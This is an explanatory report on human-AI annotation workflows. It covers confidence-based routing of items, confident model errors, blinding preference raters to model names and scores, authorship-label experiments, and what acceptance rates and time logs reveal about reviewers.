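| Below 40% | 61% | 73% | 76% |
| 40% to 68% | 64% | About 64% | About 57% |
| Above 68% | 74% | 78% | 81% |

All of the benefit came from items on which the model was confident. Showing suggestions only on those items should therefore give about the same accuracy as showing them everywhere, roughly 72%. Showing them only on uncertain items should leave accuracy near the unaided 69%. The AI's suggestions helped little on those items, even though people may seem to need help most where the task is hard.

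The estimate equates a missing suggestion with the stoplight's middle signal, but annotators would have to learn that a missing suggestion means the AI is unsure. They would also learn that the suggestions they see are nearly always right, so they might stop checking them. Participants in the experiment got feedback after every statement, which annotators rarely get, so they could more easily learn when the AI was wrong.

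### The estimate for a 2026 model

GPT-4o was a leading model when the participants took part, but models have since improved a great deal. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate how the best policy would change if the AI were GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort and web search. They keep the 2024 estimate of V and replace only the AI's probabilities, for 5,000 of the statements.

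| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People label everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI labels confident items, people see its probability on the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Giving people the final say on every statement was slightly better than full automation with GPT-4o, but would be more than three points worse with GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the best policy, people would still decide roughly one statement in seven, but their contribution would shrink from 2.3 points to 0.4. Most of those statements lie near the edge of the range where people do better, so a person's advantage on each is small.

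No participant saw GPT-5.6 Sol's output, and people who had watched a stronger model succeed might follow it more readily than V implies. The researchers examined 20 of the statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the reference label and found that 12 of the reference labels were wrong or ambiguous. Part of the gap between 86.4% and 100% therefore comes from faulty reference labels, and people can't close that part.

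### Radiologists did worse with uncertain predictions

Professionals responded differently in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. Measured against the average assessment of five experienced chest radiologists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants.

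Seeing the AI's predictions brought the radiologists' probabilities closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when its prediction was uncertain. Reading also took 4% longer with the AI. By contrast, the clinical history, which the AI was not given, improved accuracy.

The researchers identify two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves, although both came from the same image. In an invented example of the second mistake, a condition affects 10% of patients, and a faint shadow on an X-ray leads both the radiologist and the AI to put its probability at 30%. If the AI has noticed nothing else, the radiologist should stay at 30%. A radiologist who treated the AI's figure as independent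 evidence would count the shadow twice and go up to 62%. Even one who gave the AI's figure about a quarter of that weight, close to the researchers' estimate, would go up to 38%.

Fact-checkers were less exposed to this mistake because they could search the web and GPT-4o could not, so their information overlapped little with the AI's. Annotators who read the same short text as a language model are more like the radiologists, so uncertain suggestions may mislead them too. Neither experiment tested this kind of text annotation.

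For airspace opacity, an area of the lung that looks abnormally dense, the best policy again assigned most cases to either a radiologist or the AI, not both. Even if missing a case was extremely harmful, radiologists took part in only 51% of diagnoses, and in most of those they worked without the AI. If radiologists had combined the information correctly, the best policy would have shown them the AI's predictions far more often.

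Both experiments therefore support automating the items on which the AI is confident and giving the rest to people. Seeing the AI's assessment made almost no difference to the fact-checkers and made the radiologists perform worse, so withholding it is the safer default. A project that wants to help people with the uncertain items could show them evidence without a verdict, as Jain and colleagues did.

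### Savings in annotation projects

Yi describes review guided by confidence as the dominant way of combining people and language models in annotation, and cites a 2021 study that reported cost reductions of 50 to 96%. *Toward Integrating ChatGPT Into Satellite Image Annotation Workflows*, by Beck, Kemeter and colleagues, reports a saving of over 50%, with minimal effect on label quality, in a simulation that sent images with low certainty scores to people. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) adds that the scores relied on the model's own stated uncertainty.

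Jain and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they measured human raters and an automated fact-checker on the same 1,918 sentences. The fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time, and the raters' majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. Accepting the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62%, and using the raters' vote otherwise, raised accuracy to 89.3%. Only 280 sentences then needed human ratings. At the study's rate of about 25 ratings an hour and 5.5 ratings per sentence, rating them takes about 61 hours, compared with 419 for the whole set.

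The researchers picked the 62% threshold after seeing the results, which makes 89.3% slightly optimistic, but a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the fact-checker alone. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when raters saw the fact-checker's evidence without its verdict. As raters gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate. A project that chooses a display after a pilot should therefore test it again once its annotators have experience.

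Some systems send uncertain items to a stronger model before paying a person to label them. Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's labels when its confidence was at least 80% and sent the rest to Gemini 3.8 Flash. This gave a median accuracy of 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone, and cost 56% as much. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a production system for annotating e-commerce data in which a model answers easy items directly and harder ones with step-by-step reasoning. People label the items where both methods look unreliable.

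Skipping items can also save money within human review. Zouhar and colleagues put the saving at 24% of the budget if translators skipped segments that the AI judged error-free, though nobody would then find the errors the AI had missed in those segments.

### Confident errors

All these savings depend on wrong labels having low confidence. In Ibrahim and Zaki's test of empathy in peer-support conversations, Jev gave at least 90% confidence to 78% of the items and was wrong on 62% of those. If a project had accepted the high-confidence labels without review, 48% of its dataset would have had wrong labels.

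A stronger model would not have helped. None of the 19 language models scored above 31.4 on F1 averaged over the labels, where random guessing scores 33.3. Yet a small model trained on labeled examples had reached 71.6 in an earlier study. The annotators had apparently applied their categories consistently enough for a model to learn them from examples, but the large models couldn't work out that usage from the instructions. Misunderstanding a codebook doesn't make a model less confident, so its confidence can't reveal the misunderstanding.

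Reliable confidence scores on one task also don't guarantee reliable scores on the next. On Indian English dialect, where Ibrahim and Zaki had expected Jev's confidence to be least reliable, its calibration error was only 0.063 and 92% of its confident labels were right. They recommend checking the confidence score against a small set of gold labels for every new concept, which is a small effort compared with the damage in the empathy example.

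Training a classifier on machine labels can make it more confident in its errors. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares hate-speech classifiers trained on human labels with others trained on labels from language models. When they were wrong, the classifiers trained on human labels had an average confidence of 63 to 70%, compared with 72 to 80% for those trained on a Qwen model's labels. Of the errors made by the Qwen-trained classifiers, 21 to 39% had a confidence above 90%, so people who reviewed only the items below 90% would miss them. Most errors were below 90%, so reviewing those items would still find more errors than reviewing a random selection of the same size.

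### Setting a threshold and auditing what passes

The comparison between V(*x*) and automation treats human work as free. To include its cost, let *h* be a person's accuracy on a type of item, *c* the model's actual accuracy, *t* the time a person needs, and *L* the amount of work that a wrong label would cost the project. Automatic acceptance is worthwhile if

*c* > *h* − *t* / *L*

Suppose a person takes 20 seconds to label an item and is right 95% of the time, and the project considers a wrong label as bad as 400 seconds of extra work. Having a person label an item is then equivalent to 40 seconds of work on average, including the errors. The project should accept the model's label instead if such labels are right more than 90% of the time. This must be their measured accuracy, not the model's stated confidence. If labels with a stated confidence of 90% are right only 74% of the time,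 accepting one is equivalent to 104 seconds of extra work on average.

Accuracy can change as new kinds of items arrive, so the project also needs to keep checking a random share of the accepted labels. If it accepts 8,000 labels, has people label 400 of those items again, and finds that 24 of the accepted labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 6%, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. The accepted set then probably contains around 480 errors.

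The people doing this audit should not see the model's label. Otherwise they would overlook some of its errors, as people do when they make gold labels by correcting a draft. The project would then underestimate the model's error rate and might lower the threshold as a result.

An audit can check some accepted items at a higher rate than others. *ACT as Human* (2025) uses a second model to estimate the probability that each machine label is wrong, then picks items for human review at random, giving likelier errors a higher chance of selection. Even items with confident labels can still be reviewed this way, whereas a fixed threshold would exclude them. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) also uses the model's confidence to decide which items people label, aiming to keep statistical conclusions valid.

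To estimate total errors correctly, the project must know each item's chance of review. If people check 5% of high-confidence items and 50% of low-confidence ones, each error they find stands for 20 in the first group and 2 in the second. Finding ten errors in each group would mean about 200 errors among the high-confidence items and 20 among the low-confidence ones in the whole dataset. Counting only the errors found would make the two groups look equal.

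## Hiding model names, scores and the origin of drafts from raters

People who audit machine labels shouldn't see those labels while they work, and projects hide information from preference raters for much the same reason. A rater choosing the better of two answers may also see model names, scores or where a draft came from.

| On the screen | How it could sway the choice | How to hide it |
|---|---|---|
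| Name of the model or company | The rater favors a brand they like, or expects more from it | Call the answers A and B, clean filenames and metadata, discard answers in which a model names itself |
| Reward score | The rater picks the answer with the higher number, especially when the choice is close | Store the score separately until the rater has submitted a choice |
| Another judge's verdict | Agreeing takes less effort than disagreeing | Collect each verdict independently |
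| Note that a machine wrote a draft | The rater trusts the draft more, or looks harder for faults | Display human and machine drafts in the same way |
| Position | The rater leans toward the left-hand answer out of habit | Randomize the order for every pair |
| Formatting typical of one model | The rater guesses the source | Give both answers the same plain format |

Most of these steps take raters no extra time. In *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), a comparison of programs that write literature surveys, the researchers removed the programs' names and file identifiers from the PDFs, labeled the manuscripts with letters, and changed which program got which letter from topic to topic. Evaluators received neither the key to the letters nor the automatic scores before submitting their rankings.

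Randomizing the order of answers spreads position bias roughly evenly across models. Suppose raters who see two equally good answers choose the left one 55% of the time. A model that always appears on the left would win 55% of comparisons between equally good answers. With random order, chance might put it on the left in 60 of 100 pairs, which would raise its score only to 51%. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals written by language models, collects a verdict on each of its 1,200 pairs in both orders. This shows which verdicts depend on position, but it doubles the work, and a person who sees the same pair twice may remember the first choice.

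### A wrong grade labeled as human or AI

Hiding the source of a suggestion is different from hiding the suggestion. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review the suggested grade on a student's exercise. The suggested grade was always 5 out of 10. The exercise had five answers, and an on-screen checklist marked each one correct or incorrect.

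For some teachers, four of the answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggested 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also randomly assigned teachers to be told that the 5 came from either a human colleague or an AI grader. Each teacher then entered their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be off by 3 points.

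| Suggested grade | Remaining error, "human" label | Remaining error, "AI" label | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the grade was too harsh, the AI label increased the remaining error by 22%. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and counties, it added 0.30 points to the 1.38 that remained under the human label. The unadjusted averages differ by 14%. When the grade was too lenient, the label had no detectable effect. The interval for that group also includes an increase of 0.30 points, but an analysis of both groups together found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

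Goulas and colleagues' explanation for much of the harsh-grade effect, that teachers saw the AI as more competent, is doubtful. Teachers answered the questions about competence only after grading, and on average they rated the AI's ability below the human colleague's, whether the grades were harsh or lenient. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary for the public, stresses that younger, more educated and technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious about these comparisons because some of the groups' confidence intervals overlap.

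### What a source label can and cannot isolate

An experiment like this one keeps the suggestion fixed and changes only what people believe about its origin:

effect of the AI label = error when the grade is labeled "AI" − error when the same grade is labeled "human"

It doesn't measure the pull of the grade itself, because every teacher saw a 5 and there was no unassisted control.

The suggested grade probably influenced teachers much more than the label saying who had suggested it. Averaging the harsh and lenient cases cancels any general tendency to grade generously. If nearly all grades fell between 5 and the fair grade, teachers' grades differed from the fair grade by an average of 1.66 points toward the suggested 5 when they thought it came from a colleague, and 1.70 points when they thought it came from an AI. Some of this error may have another cause, since 5 is also the middle of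 the scale and some teachers may avoid extreme grades. But hiding the source alone would probably have left most of the error in place, even with a checklist on the screen that gave the right answer.

A number can influence people even when they know that it means nothing, so a project has to hide a score to remove its influence. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which studies whether earlier scores influence language models that rate text, describes a classic demonstration with a wheel of fortune. People who had just seen the wheel stop at 10 estimated that African countries made up 25% of the United Nations' members, while those who had seen it stop at 65 estimated 45%.

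### Experiments that reveal or swap authorship

A text's stated source can affect preference ratings even when raters see no score. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) tested this with passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one small incident in 99 ways. Each of 556 participants saw pairs of passages, one from the book's English translation and one by GPT-4, and chose the better match for a given style, such as Cockney or a sonnet. Some participants saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. Thirteen language models did the same task.

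| Labels | People chose GPT-4's passage | Model judges chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The text is the same under swapped and correct labels, so the difference between the results measures how much the stated author affects the choice. The difference was 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the model judges. People preferred GPT-4's passages when they saw no labels, but had no clear preference when they saw correct ones.

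The human label also named Queneau, so part of the effect on people may come from his fame. Haverals and Martin found a similar effect with neutral labels in follow-up experiments, but these used only model judges. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) found a shift in the same direction with ordinary text. Raters preferred an AI's rephrasing 51.2% of the time without labels and 68.4% of the time when it was labeled as human.

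Other experiments found smaller effects or none. In *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024), revealing the author lowered the scores of AI-written synopses by 6%. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable difference between the average ratings of short stories labeled as human (4.72), labeled as AI (4.52) or left unlabeled (4.37). But the study had only about 250 readers, and ratings varied so much from person to person that it could easily have missed a moderate penalty for the AI label.

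Task format may explain some of the disagreement. Both experiments with large shifts asked people to choose between two texts, and a slight bias can decide a close choice while barely changing a score. Preference raters make the same kind of choice, which is a reason to take the larger effects seriously.

Labels also seem to matter less in conversations with a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that labelling a chatbot as AI did not reduce its influence on people's policy views, although 97.8% of participants remembered the label. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) introduced the same chatbot to 403 American adults as either American or Chinese. People trusted the "Chinese" one less before the conversation, but it changed their opinions just as much. Neither study asked participants to compare answers. Similarly,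 in Schroeder and colleagues' work on tagging, a note that the suggested tags came from AI changed the overlap with those tags by at most 6 points.

Participants in label experiments don't always believe the label. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), some people suspected that an AI had written comments labeled as human because the writing was so polished, while others suspected that a person had written comments labeled as AI because of typos or emotional language. If many participants doubt the label, the experiment will underestimate how much a firm belief about the source matters.

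Most evidence on how the names of particular models affect ratings comes from models acting as judges, and it is inconsistent. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Claude chose its own answers 46.7% of the time without labels and 60% of the time when the answers were correctly labeled. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), where eight models ranked answers to 200 medical questions, showing the names slightly reduced the judges' preference for their own answers, by 0.09 of a ranking position. Little is known about how much a name like Claude or Gemini sways human raters.

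### Reward scores and other judges' verdicts

No published experiment seems to have shown reward scores to some preference raters and hidden them from others. The closest evidence comes from fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, who varied which parts of an AI's output raters could see. When the AI was wrong, showing its verdict with a confidence score significantly reduced raters' accuracy, while showing the verdict alone did not. But each version had only about 72 raters, and Jain and colleagues did not report a direct test of whether adding the score reduced accuracy further.

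They also tried showing raters two opposing cases, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This avoided the harm from wrong verdicts, but raters also got no benefit when the AI was right.

The way a score is displayed can also matter. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) tested several indicators of reliability beside chatbot answers. People initially trusted answers slightly more when the indicator gave the confidence in words rather than as a percentage. A reward score differs from both because it usually has no natural scale. A rater who sees 3.1 beside one answer and 2.4 beside the other can easily see which answer the model scored higher, but not whether the gap is large.

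Showing raters the reward scores would also make the reward model seem more accurate than it is, just as GPT-4 scored higher against labels from people who had seen its tags. A new reward model trained on their choices would learn some of the old one's mistakes.

Haverals and Martin's design would work well for directly testing how much scores influence raters. Three groups of raters would see the same pairs, one with no scores, one with the real scores and one with the two scores swapped. The difference between the judgments made with real scores and those made with swapped scores would measure the influence, and 500 independent judgments in each group would estimate it to within about 6 percentage points. The judgments made with swapped scores would have to be kept out of the training data.

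Seeing another judge's verdict can also anchor raters. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, compared model graders with software engineers. Two engineers labeled the same attempts without seeing each other's labels. But whenever all the model graders agreed, each engineer started from their shared verdict and decided whether to keep it. The model graders matched the main engineer's verdicts on individual criteria 85 to 86% of the time, about as often as the second engineer did. Seeing the graders' verdicts may have raised both rates of agreement. The comparison would have been much more informative, with little extra work, if the engineers had recorded their own labels first.

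### Blind comparison in public rankings and at OpenAI

The best-known public ranking of language models comes from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena. In its battle mode, a user types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one before the site reveals their names. Users can also compare two models they choose by name, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count toward the ranking. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* lets companies test unreleased models under anonymous labels. If a company then releases such a model, its score remains preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

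Users can easily try to break the anonymity by asking the models who they are, because the same two models answer follow-up questions until the user votes (Arena, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated November 2026). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes researchers who did this and identified 64 unreleased models from 10 companies. Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, but this doesn't remove votes from users who recognize a model from the way it writes.

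If even a small share of voters recognize a model, they could noticeably change a ranking. Suppose two models are equally good, but 10% of the votes come from fans who recognize one of them and always choose it. That model will win 55% of the time. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, this is a lead of about 35 points.

Arena also uses "style control", an adjustment to the statistical model that turns votes into ratings. In simplified form:

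log-odds that A beats B = (rating of A − rating of B) + *k* × (difference in style)

The style term might be the difference in length, and *k* is how strongly voters respond to it. If voters generally prefer longer answers, the adjustment keeps a wordy model from gaining rating points for its length. But voters still see the original answers, so style control doesn't stop them from recognizing a model. It would correct for the fans' votes only to the extent that those votes followed the measured style features.

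OpenAI used blind comparison for its GDPval benchmark, which tests models on professional work. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts from 44 occupations ranked unlabeled work on 220 tasks, some of it by models and some by other professionals. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but left style and content unchanged. They acknowledge that graders may still have recognized some models, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok.

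Leaving the style alone was reasonable because graders were partly judging presentation. But where a response identified its own model, the researchers could have replaced the word "Grok" without changing the quality of the work. They could also have randomized the order of each comparison without adding grading time. Collecting every judgment in both orders would have added a lot, since each comparison took a grader more than an hour on average.

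Model judges now grade a version of the same benchmark. *WorkFactory* (2026) instructs the judge not to infer a model's identity from style, filenames or metadata, and not to favor an answer because of its position. These instructions may help, but they don't remove the clues from the files.

### Recognizable style

Those clues are strong enough for a language model to identify the source of most texts from the leading labs. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs. Given a single text and no list of candidates, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gemini 4 Argon did equally well. Accuracy was at most 35% for the other eight labs, where both models and people might make systematic mistakes. For instance, the detectors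 usually mistook texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's, so a judge that favored Claude's style could also favor Kimi's.

Removing names therefore doesn't blind a model judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, most of the judges' preference for their own answers remained when they couldn't see the names. A judge could also favor a familiar style without identifying its source.

Human raters vary much more in how well they detect AI text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that frequent users of language models could reliably detect AI-written articles, while people who didn't use them were close to chance. In a test with 30 human articles and 30 by Claude, the majority vote of the experienced users was right about all 60. One of these users, who relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses, detected only 80% of Claude's articles. A project that hires experienced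 users of AI as raters may get better judgments of quality, but it will find it harder to hide the origin of drafts from them.

The length and type of text matter too. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026), readers were close to chance at telling GPT-5's haiku from human ones, but were right 67% of the time with haiku by LLaMA-2, an older model.

Projects can remove some of the clues to which model wrote an answer. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) strips out formatting and stylistic markers typical of particular models where possible, before other models rank the answers. Projects with human raters could similarly show both answers without headings, bold type or bullet points. However, *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that formatting is only a moderate part of what makes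 a model recognizable. Trained classifiers still identified the source model more than 90% of the time after researchers rephrased or translated the texts.

Heavy rewriting also changes what raters judge. If a second model rewrites both answers in the same style, raters can still compare the facts and arguments, but they can't compare the clarity or tone of the originals, and the rewriting may introduce errors. Researchers who only want to compare factual accuracy might accept this, but those who want to know which answer people would rather read should leave the text unchanged and measure how often raters recognize the source.

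### Checking whether blinding held

Researchers usually check whether the source stayed hidden by asking raters to guess it once they have finished. Jonathan, Jaroszewski and colleagues did this in *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder* (2026), using treatment plans for a disorder in which people are preoccupied with imagined or slight flaws in their appearance. Each plan listed ten exercises in order of difficulty for a fictional patient. GPT-5 wrote 72 plans, and human specialists wrote 18.

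Three other specialists rated all 90 plans. The researchers had given them a cover story that trainees wrote the plans, so they had no particular reason to look for signs of AI. They gave the AI and human plans similar scores, except that the human plans scored slightly higher on covering the range of difficulty. The researchers then revealed that AI had written some of the plans and asked the specialists to identify the AI plan in each of 18 pairs, where each pair had one AI plan and one human plan for the same patient.

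The specialists were right in 17 of 54 comparisons (31.5%), where random guessing would give 50%. Individually, they were right in 10, 6 and 1 of 18 comparisons. The specialist who was right only once was probably not guessing at random, and may have noticed a real difference but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Alternatively, this specialist may have habitually chosen the lower plan, which was always wrong because the AI's plan always appeared at the top of the screen. Randomizing the order of the plans would have distinguished these explanations.

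The other two specialists were right in 16 of 36 comparisons (44%), which is consistent with guessing. But the sample is small, and the one who got 10 of 18 right might have a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 30% to nearly 80%. The result shows that the AI plans weren't obvious, and the cover story makes it more likely that the ratings were blind, but specialists may still be able to tell the difference. In the group's earlier study of plans for obsessive-compulsive disorder, raters identified GPT-4's plans 67 to 94% of the time.

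Guesses about the source are also hard to interpret because they depend on what people like. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or an AI. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favorite, allowing for differences between people and between pictures. In a poetry experiment, 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. Each extra point on the seven-point quality scale made them 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess a human.

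Raters who assume that AI work is worse can identify it correctly when it is worse, even if they don't recognize any telltale style. If the AI's work is better, the same assumption will push their accuracy below 50%. Jonathan and colleagues suggest that low expectations of AI may have misled their specialists in this way. To reduce the problem, a project can separately analyze pairs that a rater considered equally good, and ask raters what they based their guesses on.

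After preference raters finish their last rating, and before anyone reveals the names, the project could check whether they can tell the models apart. The software would show each rater a sample of pairs in random order and ask which model wrote each answer and how sure the rater is. Asking earlier would encourage raters to think about the source while they work. With two possible sources, about 96 independent guesses give a margin of error of 10 points, and about 384 give 5. The project should examine each rater's results as well as the total, because one rater who is usually right and another who is usually wrong could average 50% even though both can tell the models apart.

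Raters can recognize the models without this changing their choices. Comparing raters who guessed right with those who guessed wrong won't show whether recognition had an effect, since their preferences may have influenced their guesses. Randomly swapping the names on a small set of pairs gives much better evidence, although raters may not believe a name that contradicts a style they know well.

### When raters should know the source

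Hiding the source can remove information that raters need. A reply that begins "When my mother had this operation" may be honest if a person wrote it but is false if a chatbot did, so honesty raters need to know which wrote it. In a test of how customers will respond to a product, the brand is part of what they respond to, so raters should see the names. Results from such a test shouldn't go into the same ranking as blind votes.

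Knowing a draft's source can also help the people who check it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of researchers editing abstracts, notes that people often report reading AI-written text more critically and concentrating on its facts. That is sensible if the model is known to invent references. A project can often pass on the useful information without naming the model, for example by telling reviewers that about one draft in 20 contains an invented reference. Reviewers then know what to look for, regardless of their opinion of a particular company. The figure has to come from a recent check, or it may mislead them as much as a model's name would.

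Researchers can also blind raters without a false story, by telling them that AI may have written some of the answers but not which ones. This is fairer to raters than a cover story like the one about trainees, but it may make them look for clues.

When raters need to judge a text independently but also need to know its origin, a project can use a judge-first workflow that reveals the source, rather than a suggestion, after the first rating. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) used this order to study disclosure. Participants read a text and rated its supposed author, learned what percentage of the text AI had generated or edited, and then rated the author again. In a labeling project, the blind rating could be used to compare models, while the second would record problems that raters could notice only if they knew the source.

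## What acceptance rates and time logs reveal

Annotation software usually records both how people work and the labels they produce. The *Behavioral Tracking and Analytics* page in the manual for Potato, an annotation tool, lists what the tool stores for each item.

| Record | What it can help to find | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on each suggestion | Someone who accepts everything | An accurate machine deserves a high acceptance rate |
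| Edits, and whether a label came from the person, the AI or a preset value | Labels that someone accepted and then changed | A right label needs no edit |
| Time on the item | Approvals too fast for reading | The clock may include breaks |
| Scroll depth | Documents that nobody scrolled through | People can scroll without reading |
| Order of items and answers | Long runs of the same label | Similar items may follow one another |

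Tools also measure time differently. Label Studio counts the time from opening an item to submitting it, including idle time, and adds it up across sessions, according to HumanSignal's *Member performance dashboard*. V7's clock pauses after 60 seconds without activity, or when the annotator switches to another browser tab, according to its *Reporting Quick Start Guide*. A ten-minute phone call while an item is open would therefore add ten minutes in Label Studio and one minute in V7. Ten minutes spent checking a fact on another website would add ten minutes in Label Studio but nothing in V7, so V7's log could make a careful annotator's work look faster than it was.

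Annotators take breaks, so the median time per item is a safer measure than the mean. If someone spends 10 seconds on each of 50 items but leaves for ten minutes during one of them, the mean is 22 seconds and the median is still 10.

### Acceptance without checking

Rubber-stamping means accepting a suggestion without checking it. It differs from anchoring because an anchored annotator may examine an item carefully and still end up too close to the machine's label. A rubber-stamped label can still be correct. If the machine is right 95% of the time, an annotator who approves everything unread will be too.

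The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on hiring software by the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a manager who looks at candidates rated "green" but only glances at "red" ones before rejecting them. The regulator counts those rejections as rubber-stamped. A project should examine its logs separately for each suggested label, since one person can check some suggestions carefully and accept others with barely a look, and an overall average could hide the difference.

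Logs can sometimes prove that an annotator didn't check a suggestion, but they can't prove that the annotator did. For example, an annotator who approved a ten-screen report without scrolling didn't read past the first screen in that tool, but one who scrolled to the end may not have read it either.

### Two reviewers with the same acceptance rate

Let *p* be the share of suggestions that are right, *o* a reviewer's overcorrection and *u* their undercorrection. The reviewer accepts a share 1 − *o* of the right suggestions and a share *u* of the wrong ones, so

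acceptance rate = *p*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *p*)*u*

In an invented example, the machine is right on 800 of 1,000 items, and two reviewers each go through all of them.

| Suggestions accepted | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right ones | 760 of 800 (95%) | 800 of 800 (100%) |
| Wrong ones | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| All | 840 of 1,000 (84%) | 840 of 1,000 (84%) |

Reviewers A and B both accept 84% of the machine's suggestions, but A misses 80 errors and B misses 40. A also changes 40 labels that were right. If both reviewers fix every wrong suggestion they reject, A's finished data has 120 errors and B's has 40.

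The acceptance rate does reveal something when it is higher than the machine's accuracy. Even a reviewer who accepts every right suggestion must then have accepted some wrong ones:

*u* ≥ (acceptance rate − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

If the machine is right 80% of the time, an acceptance rate of 84% means that at least 20% of the wrong suggestions were accepted, and a rate of 95% means that at least 75% were. A project that knows its model's accuracy can therefore find some of the worst cases from the logs. But the rate becomes less informative as the machine improves. If the machine is right 98% of the time and two reviewers accept all the right suggestions, their acceptance rates will differ by only 2 points even if one catches every error and the other catches none.

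To tell A from B, the project needs suggestions known to be wrong, either planted errors or gold items that the machine got wrong. If each reviewer sees 50 of these, A will accept about 20 and B about 10. That gap of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of nearly 18 points, so 50 items are barely enough to tell them apart.

Once the project has estimated *u*, it can work out overcorrection from the acceptance rate:

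*o* = 1 − (acceptance rate − (1 − *p*)*u*) / *p*

For A, this gives 1 − (0.84 − 0.08)/0.8, or 5%. The acceptance rate should come from a period without planted errors, because acceptance can fall after a planted error, as it did among the translators in Zouhar and colleagues' study.

### Acceptance that stayed the same

*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* used acceptance rates to test whether annotators come to trust a machine more as they work. Twenty-one students labeled tweets about government measures against the pandemic as unrelated, neutral, supportive or opposed. They worked in rounds of 100 tweets. One group of seven saw no suggestions. Another saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 expert-labeled tweets. The remaining group started with the same model, but in the second round the researchers kept retraining it on each student's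 own labels.

The group with the fixed model accepted 73% of suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second. The group with the retrained model accepted 68% and then 69%. The researchers concluded that students who receive good suggestions remain critical of them.

The stable rates make it unlikely that the students as a group gradually stopped reading and started approving everything. They still rejected more than a quarter of the suggestions in the second round, and many of those suggestions were plainly wrong. For example, the model classified a tweet about Naomi Campbell traveling in a protective suit as a comment on government measures.

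But students who are equally anchored from the first tweet to the last would also have a stable rate. The model was right on 68% of the expert-labeled tweets held back for testing. At that accuracy, an acceptance rate of 73% could mean that students accepted 26% of wrong suggestions and changed 5% of right ones, or that they accepted 48% and changed 15%. These combinations would be different if the reported rates include the control tweets described below, where the suggestions were much more accurate.

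The acceptance rates might also not have revealed a moderate change in undercorrection. If undercorrection had risen by 10 points, the acceptance rate would have risen by only about 3 points, while a comparison of two rounds with 700 decisions each has a margin of error of nearly 5 points. A fall in acceptance of correct suggestions could have offset an even larger increase. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that people who saw AI recommendations changed how much evidence they required before deciding, although their performance stayed the same. Group averages also hide differences between individuals. In the group with the retrained model, the students' acceptance rates differed more in the second round than in the first.

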